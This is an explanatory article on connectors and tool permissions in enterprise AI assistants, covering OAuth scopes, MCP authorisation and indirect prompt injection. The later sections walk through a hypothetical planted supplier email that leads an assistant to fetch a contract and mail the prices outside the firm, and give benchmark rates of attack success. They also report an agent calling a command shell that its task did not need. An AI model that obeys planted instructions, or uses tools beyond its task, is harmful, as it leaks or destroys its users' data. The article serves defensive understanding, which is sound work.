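# Plugin and connector abuse in enterprise AI copilots: the risks of file, HTTP, database, graph and scripting tools

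## What is a connector, and how does an assistant use one?

A workplace AI assistant is a language model inside an office product that answers questions and can call tools. "Copilot" is a common product name for one. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it, such as one that reads a file, queries a database or sends a web request. A connector gives the assistant a set of tools for another system, along with the credentials to use them. Once a company has connected its assistant to its mail, documents and customer database, an employee can ask one question in plain English and get an answer that draws on all three.

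Connector abuse means inducing such an assistant to gather data or take actions that its user never asked for. An attacker can sometimes do this without touching the company's network, by planting instructions in a document or email that the assistant will later read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Some cases involve no attacker, only an assistant with more access than its task needed. Both kinds of failure depend on how connectors normally work, which is easiest to follow in a request where nothing goes wrong.

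### One request from start to finish

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an assistant to summarise this week's supplier emails. Anthropic gives a similar request, summarising email conversations about a product launch, as an example of what its assistant Claude can do with a Microsoft 365 account.

Earlier, the manager had signed in to the mail account through the assistant and accepted a consent screen. The mail provider then issued an access token, a credential that lets software act on an account without the password, and the assistant's software stored it.

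When the manager's request comes in, the software assembles the model's context, the text it will work from. The context contains the request and a list of the available tools. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking assistants to tools and data, each tool has a name, a schema (a formal list of the inputs it takes) and usually a description in ordinary language.

The model now writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the mail-search tool and fills in a date range and perhaps some supplier names. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch announcement for an early form of connector, explains that a language model on its own can only "emit text", and that another process has to carry out any instructions in it. Here that process is the assistant's software, which recognises the call, may ask the manager to approve it, attaches the stored token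 and sends the request to the mail service. The model never needs to see the token.

The mail service checks the token and returns, say, fourteen messages. The software adds them to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The model may then have enough to write a summary. If one message mentions a revised price list in a shared folder, the model may instead write a second call, to a file tool. The process repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another call.

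Nobody programmed that particular sequence. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, treat this as a main difference from older software, whose workflows developers largely fix in advance. The model sometimes chooses tools that the task doesn't need. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, gave an agent built on the since-superseded GPT-5.1 a task that needed only file reading and writing, and in four of ten runs the agent also called a command shell. Ten runs is a tiny sample, but the result shows why the list of available tools matters even for a modest request.

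Two details of this loop matter most for security. The first is that the fourteen emails, all written by people outside the company, end up in the same context as the manager's request. The second is that human approval is optional. Under the MCP specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users settings that range from asking every time to, for some apps, allowing all actions without asking. These settings control only when ChatGPT asks for approval, not what the connector can access.

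The loop can also start without a person prompting the assistant. Eligible ChatGPT users can set up tasks that run when a Gmail or Slack message arrives, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request. If an action requires approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Otherwise, an outsider can make the assistant act by sending an email that matches the task's conditions.

### What the connector supplies

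Microsoft describes the usual arrangement in a white paper on rival assistants. The user signs in with Microsoft's identity service and consents to an application, and the outside company then receives tokens that let it query the files the user can open. A token's access depends on its scope, which lists the operations or data it allows, and on whose identity the connector uses. Anthropic warns that when a custom connector uses one shared credential, Claude can access whatever that credential can access.

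An MCP server is a connector built to the MCP standard. Despite its name, it may run on the employee's own laptop rather than on a remote machine. Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* describes three parts: the host, which is the application the employee uses; the client, a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server; and the server, which offers the tools. The client gets the list of tools from the server, sends it the model's calls and returns the results.

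Whoever built the server writes the tool descriptions that go into the model's context, so a third party has added text to the conversation before the assistant opens any email. The specification therefore requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### From plugins to MCP servers

ChatGPT's March 2023 plugins already had most of this structure. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Slack and Zapier, built the first ones. Each plugin came with a small file containing one description for people and another for the model. OpenAI hosted two more plugins itself. One was a web browser that could fetch pages but not submit forms. The other ran Python code without internet access in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what code can reach. Before launch, OpenAI's testers had found that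 plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and carry out prompt injection.

The plugins lasted about a year. Zapier, which links business applications to one another, told users that they could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024 and that existing ones would stop on 9 April. MIT Sloan noted that custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, could serve a similar function.

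OpenAI had predicted in 2023 that open standards would emerge, and the one that did came from its competitor Anthropic. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published in November 2024, started from the complaint that every new data source needed its own custom integration. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred business systems this way could require a thousand integrations. A shared standard needs one piece of work per assistant and one per system, or 110 in all. Anthropic released ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and the Postgres database, among others.

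Other makers quickly adopted the standard. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) announced MCP's move to a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it, and developers were running more than 10,000 public servers. When the current version was released on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits. Downloads include automated ones, so the figure is a better measure of developers' uptake than of how many employees use connectors. The new version makes it more practical for servers to pause during a call and ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to have users confirm queries that would delete data.

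Zapier once offered a ChatGPT plugin but now directs people to an MCP server that reaches more than 9,000 applications.

### Copied in advance or fetched on request

Connectors retrieve data in two ways. A synced connector copies content into an index that the assistant's maker runs, and refreshes the copy periodically. A federated connector instead queries the source when the user asks a question. OpenAI offers both for ChatGPT. According to its guidance for school administrators, *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026), syncing makes retrieval faster and more specific, and without it ChatGPT makes a one-time request to the connected system. The same guidance advises against syncing highly sensitive sources.

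Federated and synced connectors behave differently when permissions change. If the purchasing manager loses access to a contracts folder at noon, the document service will refuse a federated connector's request at 12:01, because it checks the token on every request. A synced connector that copied the folder overnight may keep answering from its copy until the next refresh. Microsoft calls this interval the "stale permissions window".

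Microsoft tested four assistants against SharePoint, its document store, on 18 May 2026. None of them opened a file that the user had no right to see, but Microsoft cautioned that the synced connectors in ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise apply permissions as of the last sync. Microsoft sells one of the four products and wrote the paper to argue for it, and it does not say how long the delay lasts. The delay follows from how copying works, and Microsoft also offers synced connectors, which copy Google Drive, Confluence and ServiceNow content into its own index on a recurring schedule. If a user loses access to a file in Google Drive, Copilot could presumably still show it to them until the next sync.

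The two designs also need different credentials. To set up one of Microsoft's ready-made synced connectors, an administrator needs administrative access to the source system, plus an API key or a service account (an account that belongs to a program). A federated connector queries the source on behalf of the signed-in user, so it avoids both the lasting copy of the data and the powerful credential. Whatever it retrieves still passes to the assistant's maker, though, and even a search that returns no full document can reveal file names and snippets.

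### The main assistants in late 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot works directly on an organisation's Microsoft mail, files and chats, and uses synced and federated connectors for everything else. Microsoft says the federated connectors use MCP to fetch data at query time.

ChatGPT's business editions connect to outside services through what OpenAI now calls apps, including Google Drive, Slack, SharePoint and GitHub. OpenAI also documents a connection to MCP servers managed by the database company Snowflake. It has revived the word "plugin", which in OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* now means a package of apps and written instructions for a task. ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant. OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, and affected Enterprise customers have been unable to create new ones since 26 October 2026.

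Anthropic keeps the word "connector" for Claude. Its directory is an open catalogue of MCP servers, some of which Anthropic has verified and others it lists as community connectors. The Microsoft 365 connector searches SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams. Anthropic states that if administrators turn on the connector's write tools, Claude can also use a work account to send emails, manage calendar events, create and update files and post Teams messages, but cannot send attachments. Google's Gemini Enterprise also has Microsoft 365 connectors, including some that meet Microsoft's test for synced connectors.

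### Five families of tools

The tools in these products fall into five broad families. The graph family is named after Microsoft Graph, the single programming interface to an organisation's mail, files, calendars, chats and staff directory in Microsoft 365. The table shows the most each family can usually do, though a particular connector may allow much less.

| Family | What it can read | What it can change | Can it send data out? |
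|---|---|---|---|
| File | Documents, shared folders, code repositories | Create, edit, delete or share files | Yes, if it can share a file or write where outsiders can read |
| HTTP | Web pages, and any internal service within its network reach | Whatever the receiving site accepts | Yes, with every request |
| Database | Any table that its account may query | Records and tables, if the account may write | Seldom by itself |
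| Graph | Mail, files, calendars, chats, directory | Send mail and messages, edit files and events | Yes, by email or message |
| Scripting | Whatever the sandbox leaves within reach | Files, settings and any system whose credentials it holds | Yes, unless the sandbox blocks the network |

Kim and colleagues sort tools more simply, into retrieval tools that collect information and execution tools that change something. HTTP tools fit that division badly because fetching a page means sending an address to someone else's computer, and the address can contain data. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that restricting its browser to fetching pages reduced certain risks but did not eliminate them.

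The risk of a scripting tool depends almost entirely on its sandbox. OpenAI's first Python tool had no network connection, so it could not send anything out directly. Goel describes a riskier but common arrangement in which the code runs in an environment that already contains passwords or keys for other systems, and every command the model issues can use them. A sandbox limits what planted instructions can achieve, but it does not by itself stop a model from following them.

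The last column of the table also treats each family alone, but several may be available in one conversation. Data from a database tool with no outbound route can still leave the company if the same assistant can browse the web. This mixing is part of normal use. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT can use information from connected apps to inform its web searches. If the purchasing manager asks whether a supplier is in financial trouble, the assistant may use a detail from a private email to write a better query, and that detail then leaves the company as a search term.

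## Whose permissions does the assistant act with, and who sets them?

The purchasing manager's assistant could use that private email because the manager had earlier accepted a consent screen. The screen is part of OAuth, a standard much older than AI assistants and widely used to give programs access tokens. Many programs that use OAuth do one predictable job, such as copying appointments into a calendar, so a person reading the consent screen can guess what the program will do. An assistant's consent screen, however, covers any call the model may later write.

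### From the consent screen to the token

The connector's developer first decides which permissions, called scopes, to request. In Microsoft's system, the connector sends the user's browser to a sign-in page and lists the requested scopes in the URL. Microsoft's sample request is for permission to read the user's calendar and send mail as the user. In MCP, the server's developer also influences this choice. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the client first contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and should specify the scopes it requires. If it specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list.

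Next, a user or an administrator has to consent. The consent prompt lists the permissions and names the app's publisher. In Microsoft's identity platform, users can consent to many kinds of access to their own data, while administrators can consent for everyone in the organisation. Access without a signed-in user generally requires an administrator's consent. The platform shows the prompt when it finds no earlier consent, so an employee whose company has approved a connector centrally may never see it.

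Microsoft has been shifting this decision from employees to administrators. Its customer notice *MC1097272* (2025) announced that users would by default no longer be able to give third-party apps access to their files and sites, but could ask an administrator to consent instead. The change took effect in July and August 2025 and did not affect organisations that had already set their own consent rules. The Microsoft-managed default policy also stops users from approving permissions to read their mail. Microsoft's *MC1304287* added eight permissions, covering contacts, tasks and people, to those users cannot approve. A practitioner's blog post, Topedia's *Microsoft-managed default app consent policy will block 8 additional permissions*, gives July 2026 as the end of that rollout.

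An administrator probably knows more about security than the purchasing manager, but less about which folders the manager needs for work. Approving a connector for several thousand people also means approving it for jobs the administrator has never heard of.

Once someone has consented, the authorization server, which issues tokens, determines what access the connector gets. It may grant fewer scopes than the connector requested. It may also issue a refresh token, a second credential that the connector can exchange for new access tokens as old ones expire, without involving the user. Microsoft describes refresh tokens as long-lived, but its consent page mentions them only as permission to "Maintain access to data you have given it access to". That line currently appears on every consent page, even for apps that will receive no refresh token, so users can learn little from it about how long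 access will last.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses MCP, points out that OAuth captures consent only once. The assistant may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user never pictured. If a manager approves a mail connector in January to summarise supplier emails, the mail service treats that approval as also covering whatever the assistant looks up in November.

Access ends when someone revokes the consent or the connector can no longer renew its token. According to Microsoft, an app loses access as soon as an administrator revokes the scope. But SharePoint accepts any scope in a valid token, so a token issued a few minutes earlier may keep working until it expires.

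### Three rules for what an assistant can reach

The scope and the connector's identity together determine which files an assistant can open. Let S be the files the scope covers, U the files the user may open, and M the files the assistant's maker may open. The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets.

With delegated access, the connector acts for a signed-in user and can reach a file only if both its scope and the user's own rights allow it. According to Microsoft, SharePoint works out the app's permissions and the user's permissions separately and then intersects them. The connector therefore cannot open a file that is closed to the user, and a user who may edit a file cannot edit it through a read-only connector.

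**Application access reaches S.** The connector acts in its own name, so no user's rights narrow the scope. Microsoft considers this higher risk and prefers delegated access where possible. Background jobs such as backups need application access because no single employee can open everything they have to copy. If an assistant uses it to answer employees' questions, the surrounding software must determine what each employee is allowed to see, because the token is no longer limited to that employee's permissions.

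**When an assistant uses the credentials of the employee who built it, it can reach whatever both its scope and that employee's permissions allow, whoever is asking.** This can happen in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants, which it calls agents. The employee who builds an agent, known as its maker, can connect a tool to it with a personal account. Microsoft says the agent then uses "the maker's credentials, not the end user's credentials". When a colleague asks a question, the agent therefore searches the maker's files. The agent's scope still limits the search, but the colleague's own permissions do not.

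There can be sensible reasons for this. A warehouse manager might build an agent that answers questions about stock levels for sales staff who have no account on the stock system. But the sales staff also gain access to anything else the agent's account can read within the tool's scope. Microsoft (2026) lists the practice in its security guidance for Copilot Studio as a risk of privilege escalation, meaning that people gain rights nobody gave them, and of bypassing the separation of duties.

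In Copilot Studio, an agent's maker decides whose credentials it uses. The default is the end user's credentials, and Microsoft says that an automatic scan warns makers who change the setting. Makers can still go ahead, and may see only that the agent now works for everyone. A Microsoft notice republished by the IT company itelio announced a control that lets administrators forbid the use of makers' credentials altogether, with general availability on 25 August 2026. The control is off by default.

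The same problem arises outside Microsoft's products whenever an assistant runs on one powerful account. Goel describes an assistant with company-wide credentials for source code. An employee with no access to a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents, and so can an intruder who has taken over that employee's account. Neither case requires a software malfunction. Goel proposes a token that carries the authority of the person asking, which restores S ∩ U. Managing these tokens takes more work, and some tasks become awkward when the scopes are narrow.

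### A worked example

In an invented example, a firm has 100,000 files. The user is allowed to open 12,000 of them, and the person who made the assistant is allowed to open 40,000. Both are allowed to open all 300 files on one project site. The user asks a question whose answer is in one of those 300 files.

| Whose permissions | Scope covers all files | Scope covers only the project site |
|---|---|---|
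| User's (delegated) | 12,000 | 300 |
| The program's own (application) | 100,000 | 300 |
| Maker's | 40,000 | 300 |

With the broad scope, the choice of identity makes a large difference. Application access reaches 88,000 files that the user isn't allowed to open. The maker's credentials reach between 28,000 and 39,700 such files. The lower figure assumes that the maker's 40,000 files include all 12,000 that the user can open. The higher figure assumes that the two people share access only to the project site.

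Delegated access brings that number to zero, and in that sense vendors can truthfully say that an assistant respects a user's permissions. But the assistant can still reach 11,999 files that the task does not require. If a planted instruction misleads the assistant, it can retrieve those files as easily as the right one.

Limiting the scope to the site cuts the reach to 300 files in every row. The numbers are equal only on the assumption that both people may open the whole site. If the user may open only 200 of the 300 files, delegated access reaches 200, while the other two arrangements still reach 300. For a colleague with no rights on the site, delegated access reaches nothing, but an agent running on the maker's credentials still reaches all 300.

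These counts cover what the assistant could open, not what it reads in a given conversation. They also don't measure harm, since one payroll file may matter more than the rest of the site.

### How narrow real scopes can be

Microsoft's reference for Microsoft Graph lists hundreds of permissions. Five of those for reading files and sites show the range.

| Permission | With a signed-in user | Without one |
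|---|---|---|
| Files.Read | The user's own files | Not available |
| Files.Read.All | Every file the user can open | Every file in the organisation |
| Sites.Read.All | Documents and lists in every site the user can open | Documents and lists in every site |
| Sites.Selected | Chosen sites, within the user's rights | Chosen sites |
| Files.SelectedOperations.Selected | Chosen files, within the user's rights | Chosen files |

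In the invented firm, Files.Read.All covers 12,000 files as a delegated permission and 100,000 as an application permission. Both types have the same name, so someone reviewing a list of approved connectors has to check which type each connector holds.

Sites.Selected matches the right-hand column of the worked example. When an administrator consents to it, the connector initially has no access to any site. Someone then has to give the connector a role, such as read or write, on a particular site, and the connector has to present a token that contains the scope. An administrator can later remove the role on one site, or revoke the scope to end the connector's access to every site it reached through that scope.

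File-level permission could limit the assistant to the one file that the task needs, but it is harder to manage. A SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from the site, and assigning a connector to a single file breaks that inheritance. Microsoft warns customers to watch SharePoint's limits on the number of such exceptions.

The reference lists delegated Files.Read.All as needing no administrator approval, but the delegated permission for selected files as needing it. Going by those labels, an employee could approve a connector's access to every file the employee can open, but not to a single chosen file. The 2025 change in default settings stopped employees from approving Files.Read.All for third-party apps, though organisations with their own consent rules may still allow it.

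Google and GitHub offer similar choices. A connector for Google Drive can request `drive.readonly`, which covers all the files the user can view, or `drive.file`, which covers only files that the app created or that the user has opened with it. GitHub's fine-grained personal access tokens let their owner pick individual repositories and set separate permissions for reading and writing. The `repo` scope on GitHub's older tokens covers every repository the owner can access, including private ones.

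### How MCP's authorisation rules developed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) was first released in November 2024 without a full set of rules for tokens. Its changelog of 26 March 2025 lists the addition of an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1. Later revisions have mostly dealt with weaknesses in how clients, servers and authorisation servers identify one another.

The 18 June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) classed MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which check tokens before giving access (Model Context Protocol, 2025, changelog). It also required clients to name the server for which they want a token. A server must now reject any token issued for a different one. Without that rule, a malicious server could collect a token from an employee's assistant and try it on the company's document store.

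The 25 November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added incremental consent, which is the main way the protocol supports narrow grants. A connector can begin with permission to read files and request permission to write only when a task needs it. When the model first makes a call that would change a file, the server rejects the call and names the missing scope, and the client asks the user for new consent.

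The current revision, of 28 July 2026, guards against confusion between authorization servers. An assistant with many connectors deals with several of these servers, and an attacker who controls one might trick the client into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog therefore requires clients to check the issuer's name, when the reply contains one, before they exchange the code for a token. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate. Authorization servers "should" include their name but do not yet have to, and if an honest server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client skips the check.

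According to Descope, which sells identity software, the same release made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension of MCP. With this extension, an employer's own sign-in system decides which assistants may reach which servers on behalf of which employees, and the employees see no consent screens. This suits companies that do not want each employee to judge a list of scopes, but it also means employees may not know what the assistant can reach.

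Authorisation has remained optional through all of these revisions. Under the specification, servers that run on the employee's own machine and communicate directly with the assistant should not use this procedure, but should take their credentials from the local environment, such as a key the employee saved in a settings file. Such a key never passes through MCP's consent screen, and what it permits depends on whoever created it. The protocol now has detailed rules for requesting a scope, but each server's developer still decides what a scope covers.

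### Why connectors ask for too much

Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients fall back on requesting every scope a server lists, because the developer of a general-purpose assistant doesn't know what the employee will ask or how a particular server divides up its functions. Under the specification, the list should be a minimal set, with further scopes requested as tasks require them. But if the server's developer has listed every scope, the client requests them all. The MCP project's security guidance describes this combination as the way tokens end up with broad access to files, databases and administration. Anyone who stole such a token would get all of that access.

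The services behind the connectors can also lead developers to request broad permissions. SharePoint's system for sharing files is older than its scopes, and Microsoft acknowledges that the two do not fit exactly. No ordinary scope lets an app edit only one list, so Microsoft created the selected scopes, which require an extra step. A developer who wants a connector to work straight after sign-in has an incentive to avoid that step and request access to all sites.

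The MCP project notes that users decline consent dialogs that list too many scopes. A developer could respond by requesting less access, or by replacing ten precise scopes with one broad scope that fits on one line. The broad scope makes logs less useful because every action appears under the same permission.

Permissions then accumulate. Under the MCP specification, a client that needs an extra scope should request it together with all the scopes it requested before. A connector that once needed write access will therefore request it again when it later needs something unrelated. In Microsoft's system, once consent has been given, the user generally sees no new prompt, and the connector can use a refresh token to keep getting access tokens. Microsoft tightened the rules for new consents in 2025 and 2026, but finding and removing old ones is a separate task. The MCP project's guidance says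 that over-broad requests come to look normal where nobody measures scope growth, but it gives no figures for how common the problem is.

### The case for broader grants

Narrow scopes can stop a client from working. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* is a first-hand account from WunderGraph, which makes software for connecting APIs. Its server followed the security guidance and named only the scope that each operation required. A client that did not keep its earlier scopes lost permission for one operation when it gained permission for another, and got stuck in an endless loop of authorisation requests. The 2026 specification addresses this failure by requiring clients to carry old scopes forward, which causes scopes to accumulate.

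Goel warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many permission requests stop reading them. The MCP project's guidance accordingly recommends that servers request the scopes an operation needs along with related ones that people commonly use together, rather than the smallest possible grant. It also defends requesting every listed scope as a fallback, on the ground that the user and the authorization server can then decide what to allow. That defence is weak where the consent screen only lets the user accept or refuse the whole list.

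Speed is a poor reason to give an assistant broad permissions. In *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services*, Chinthareddy (2025) connected a coding assistant to an MCP server through a company sign-in system and gave each role its own permission scopes. In the example, developers could search documentation and code, while contractors could search only documentation. Once the server had stored the necessary keys, checking a token took about 5 milliseconds, compared with 90 to 120 milliseconds for a whole tool call. Setup caused most of the trouble, especially registering the client with the sign-in system. This one engineer's case study did not test whether the scopes would contain an attack, but Chinthareddy still ranks scope design above every other measure for preventing over-privileged assistants.

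How much more data a broader grant exposes depends on where its boundary lies. In the invented firm, widening a delegated scope from one file to the project site adds 299 files, most of them probably relevant to the same work, and could save a prompt each time the user turns to another document. Widening it again to everything the user can open adds 11,700 more files but saves a prompt only when the user changes projects.

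## How can an email or document make an assistant misuse its tools?

A narrow scope limits what an assistant can reach, no matter whose instructions it follows. Those instructions normally come from the employee who typed the request, but the assistant also reads text written by strangers and can sometimes follow instructions in it.

Suppose one of the purchasing manager's fourteen supplier emails comes from someone who wants to know what the firm pays a competitor. Most of the email is an ordinary note about delivery dates, but the sender has also included a request for the assistant to find the competitor's contract and send the prices to an outside address. The manager never opens the email, having asked for a summary to avoid reading all fourteen.

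The request runs as usual until the model reads that email. If the attack works, the model calls the file tool to fetch the competitor's contract and the mail tool to send out the prices, then writes the summary. Unless the software asks for approval along the way, the manager sees only a normal answer.

This is indirect prompt injection. Kim and colleagues class the sender as an external adversary, someone who cannot interact with the assistant directly but can change material it may later retrieve. This attacker has the least access of the three kinds they describe, but they consider the scenario highly realistic. The sender in this example needs only the manager's email address.

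### One stream of text

A language model receives all its input, including the user's request and emails from strangers, as a single stream of text. The software can label where an email begins and ends, but the labels are also text in that stream. Training makes the model likely to respect the labels but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Willison (2025), a software developer, recalls in the blog post *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* coining the term "prompt injection" and naming it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Greshake and colleagues gave an early account of indirect prompt injection in 2023, the year ChatGPT gained its first plugins. Their paper is still a standard reference. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) cites it for the way planted instructions can lead an assistant to leak data silently.

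In an SQL injection, a website asks for something harmless, such as a customer's name, and inserts the reply into a database command. An attacker types part of a command instead of a name, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database can treat that text only as a value.

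Language models do not inherently separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar cure. A database handles commands and values differently, so software can enforce the separation, but a language model handles all text by predicting what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious passages. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

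Willison and David C both trace the problem to the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, so they disagree less than their choice of comparison suggests. Willison also says that nobody knows a completely reliable way to prevent the attack.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not solve the problem either, because many of those instructions are legitimate. A supplier might ask the manager to confirm an order by Friday, and the manager might want the assistant to draft the confirmation. That request and the planted one both come from outsiders, and the model has to guess which one the manager would agree to.

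Scanning for known attack phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C advises companies to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

### Why the access checks pass

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. For example, an office print service that can open every file would be a confused deputy if a junior employee could get it to print the payroll. The usual fix is for the service to check the rights of the person asking.

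Delegated permissions already apply that fix to connectors, so the manager cannot use the assistant to read the payroll. This protects the company from its own employee but not from the supplier, because the assistant sends every call with the manager's token.

The document service confirms that the token is valid, that its scope covers the contract, and that the manager has the right to open it. The mail service makes similar checks before sending the message, and they pass because the manager is allowed to send email. Neither service can detect that a stranger's text led the model to write the call. The activity log may also look ordinary, since purchasing managers routinely open contracts and write to suppliers.

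David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer or limit the damage. David C therefore recommends planning for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. For the invented firm in the worked example, the worst case covers 12,000 files under a broad delegated scope, or 300 under a narrow one, plus whatever the mail tool can send. David C suggests that if a company cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

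The post also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The supplier has no right to open the firm's contracts, so an assistant that had just read the supplier's email would lose its file tool. This would have stopped the theft, but it would also prevent the assistant from comparing a supplier's email with the contract for the manager, an obvious use for an assistant connected to both.

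### Three conditions for data theft

Willison identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant:

- It can read private data.
- It takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It has an outbound channel, a route by which its output or tool calls can reach an outside party.

A single mail connector can give an assistant access to private messages, expose it to text from anyone who emails the mailbox, and let it send data out. More often, a company creates this combination with several connectors, each of which looks reasonable to the administrator who approves it. For example, a connector to the contracts folder supplies private data, and a web tool supplies both outside text and a way to send data out.

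This kind of theft requires private data the assistant can access, untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, and an outbound channel for the data, so removing any one of these prevents it. Companies need to define each condition broadly, though. Untrusted content includes a tool description written by a malicious developer, although Kim and colleagues treat attacks through tool descriptions as a separate category called tool poisoning. An outbound channel can be as simple as an image that the assistant's window loads from a website, or a link that the user clicks. If the thief is a coworker, the data may only have to reach a shared folder.

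Vendors' fixes have mostly addressed the third condition, a route for sending data out. Willison's post lists fourteen AI products in which the problem had appeared between April 2023 and February 2025. It adds three more from the weeks before it was published, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the researchers' demonstration became known as EchoLeak. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route. The models could still follow planted instructions, but they could no longer send the data that way. A vendor can close routes in its own product, but it can't do much when a customer connects another company's tool and opens a new one.

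The best current models resist most attempts at theft, even when all three conditions hold. Noyan calls an assistant with all three "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong if it means that every attempt succeeds. But when a model fails to resist, no access control prevents the theft.

The conditions also don't cover every kind of harm. Suppose the planted passage contains an instruction to delete the contracts folder. The attack needs only untrusted content and a file tool that can delete. The assistant doesn't have to read anything private or send anything outside the company. The same is true of changing a record or overwriting a file. Noyan separates read access from write access for this reason. Read access mainly creates a risk that data will leak, while write access lets an attacker impersonate the user or make lasting changes.

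Some attacks do not need an instruction. Kim and colleagues describe malicious data injection, in which the attacker plants a false value and waits for the assistant to use it in a sensitive operation. If a supplier's email gives a fraudulent bank account number and a manager asks the assistant to prepare the payment, the assistant may follow the manager's instructions and still direct the payment to the attacker. Even a model that could separate instructions from data without error would make this mistake.

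Willison offers the three conditions only as a test for data theft, and they work well for that. A company that used them as a complete safety checklist could approve an assistant that can't send data out but has full permission to delete it.

### How often current models follow planted instructions

Developers measure a model's resistance by planting instructions in the results of simulated tools and checking whether the model follows them. AgentDojo is a well-known public test of this kind. Many of these tests have become too easy to show which of two good models is more resistant. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had reached the top of most public tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports the same for the company's latest models on commonly used tests.

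Anthropic now uses a harder test, which the security company Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several model developers. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. The planted instructions would cause irreversible harm if the assistant followed them, including data theft, data destruction and unintended payments. The attacks come from a competition in which participants tried to fool leading models, and the final set contains 1,130 that worked across several of them.

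The Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report accompanying the model, gives the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in fifteen attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

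A single attack attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran these comparisons and has an interest in the result. It tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards that would have helped its competitors.

Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, did better than the other two. This matters for companies that use a cheaper model for bulk work such as sorting mail. Cheap models are improving as well. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive tasks, has made progress.

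All of these results come from a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can try something new. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attackers who adapt to the defence, as a reason not to rely on fixed sets. It therefore also uses Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice. In the coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% succeeded, with at least one success in 13 scenarios.

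However, Shade was trained on these scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it to test the new ones, which may partly explain Opus 5's good score. In other respects the test favours the attacker, which knows the scenarios in advance and can fail 199 times without being detected.

An assistant's vulnerability also depends on the kind of work it is doing. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test, but in 29.7% in a browser test with 129 simulated environments and ten attempts at each. The browser figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were 3.70% and 0.93%. All of these figures are for models that reason at length before they act, without extra safeguards. A company that connects an assistant to mail and documents should not assume that it will resist attacks there as well as it does in coding tests.

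Extra safeguards reduced the rates further. Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and some add a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test's 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. In the coding test, probes alone cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and attacks still succeeded in 4 scenarios.

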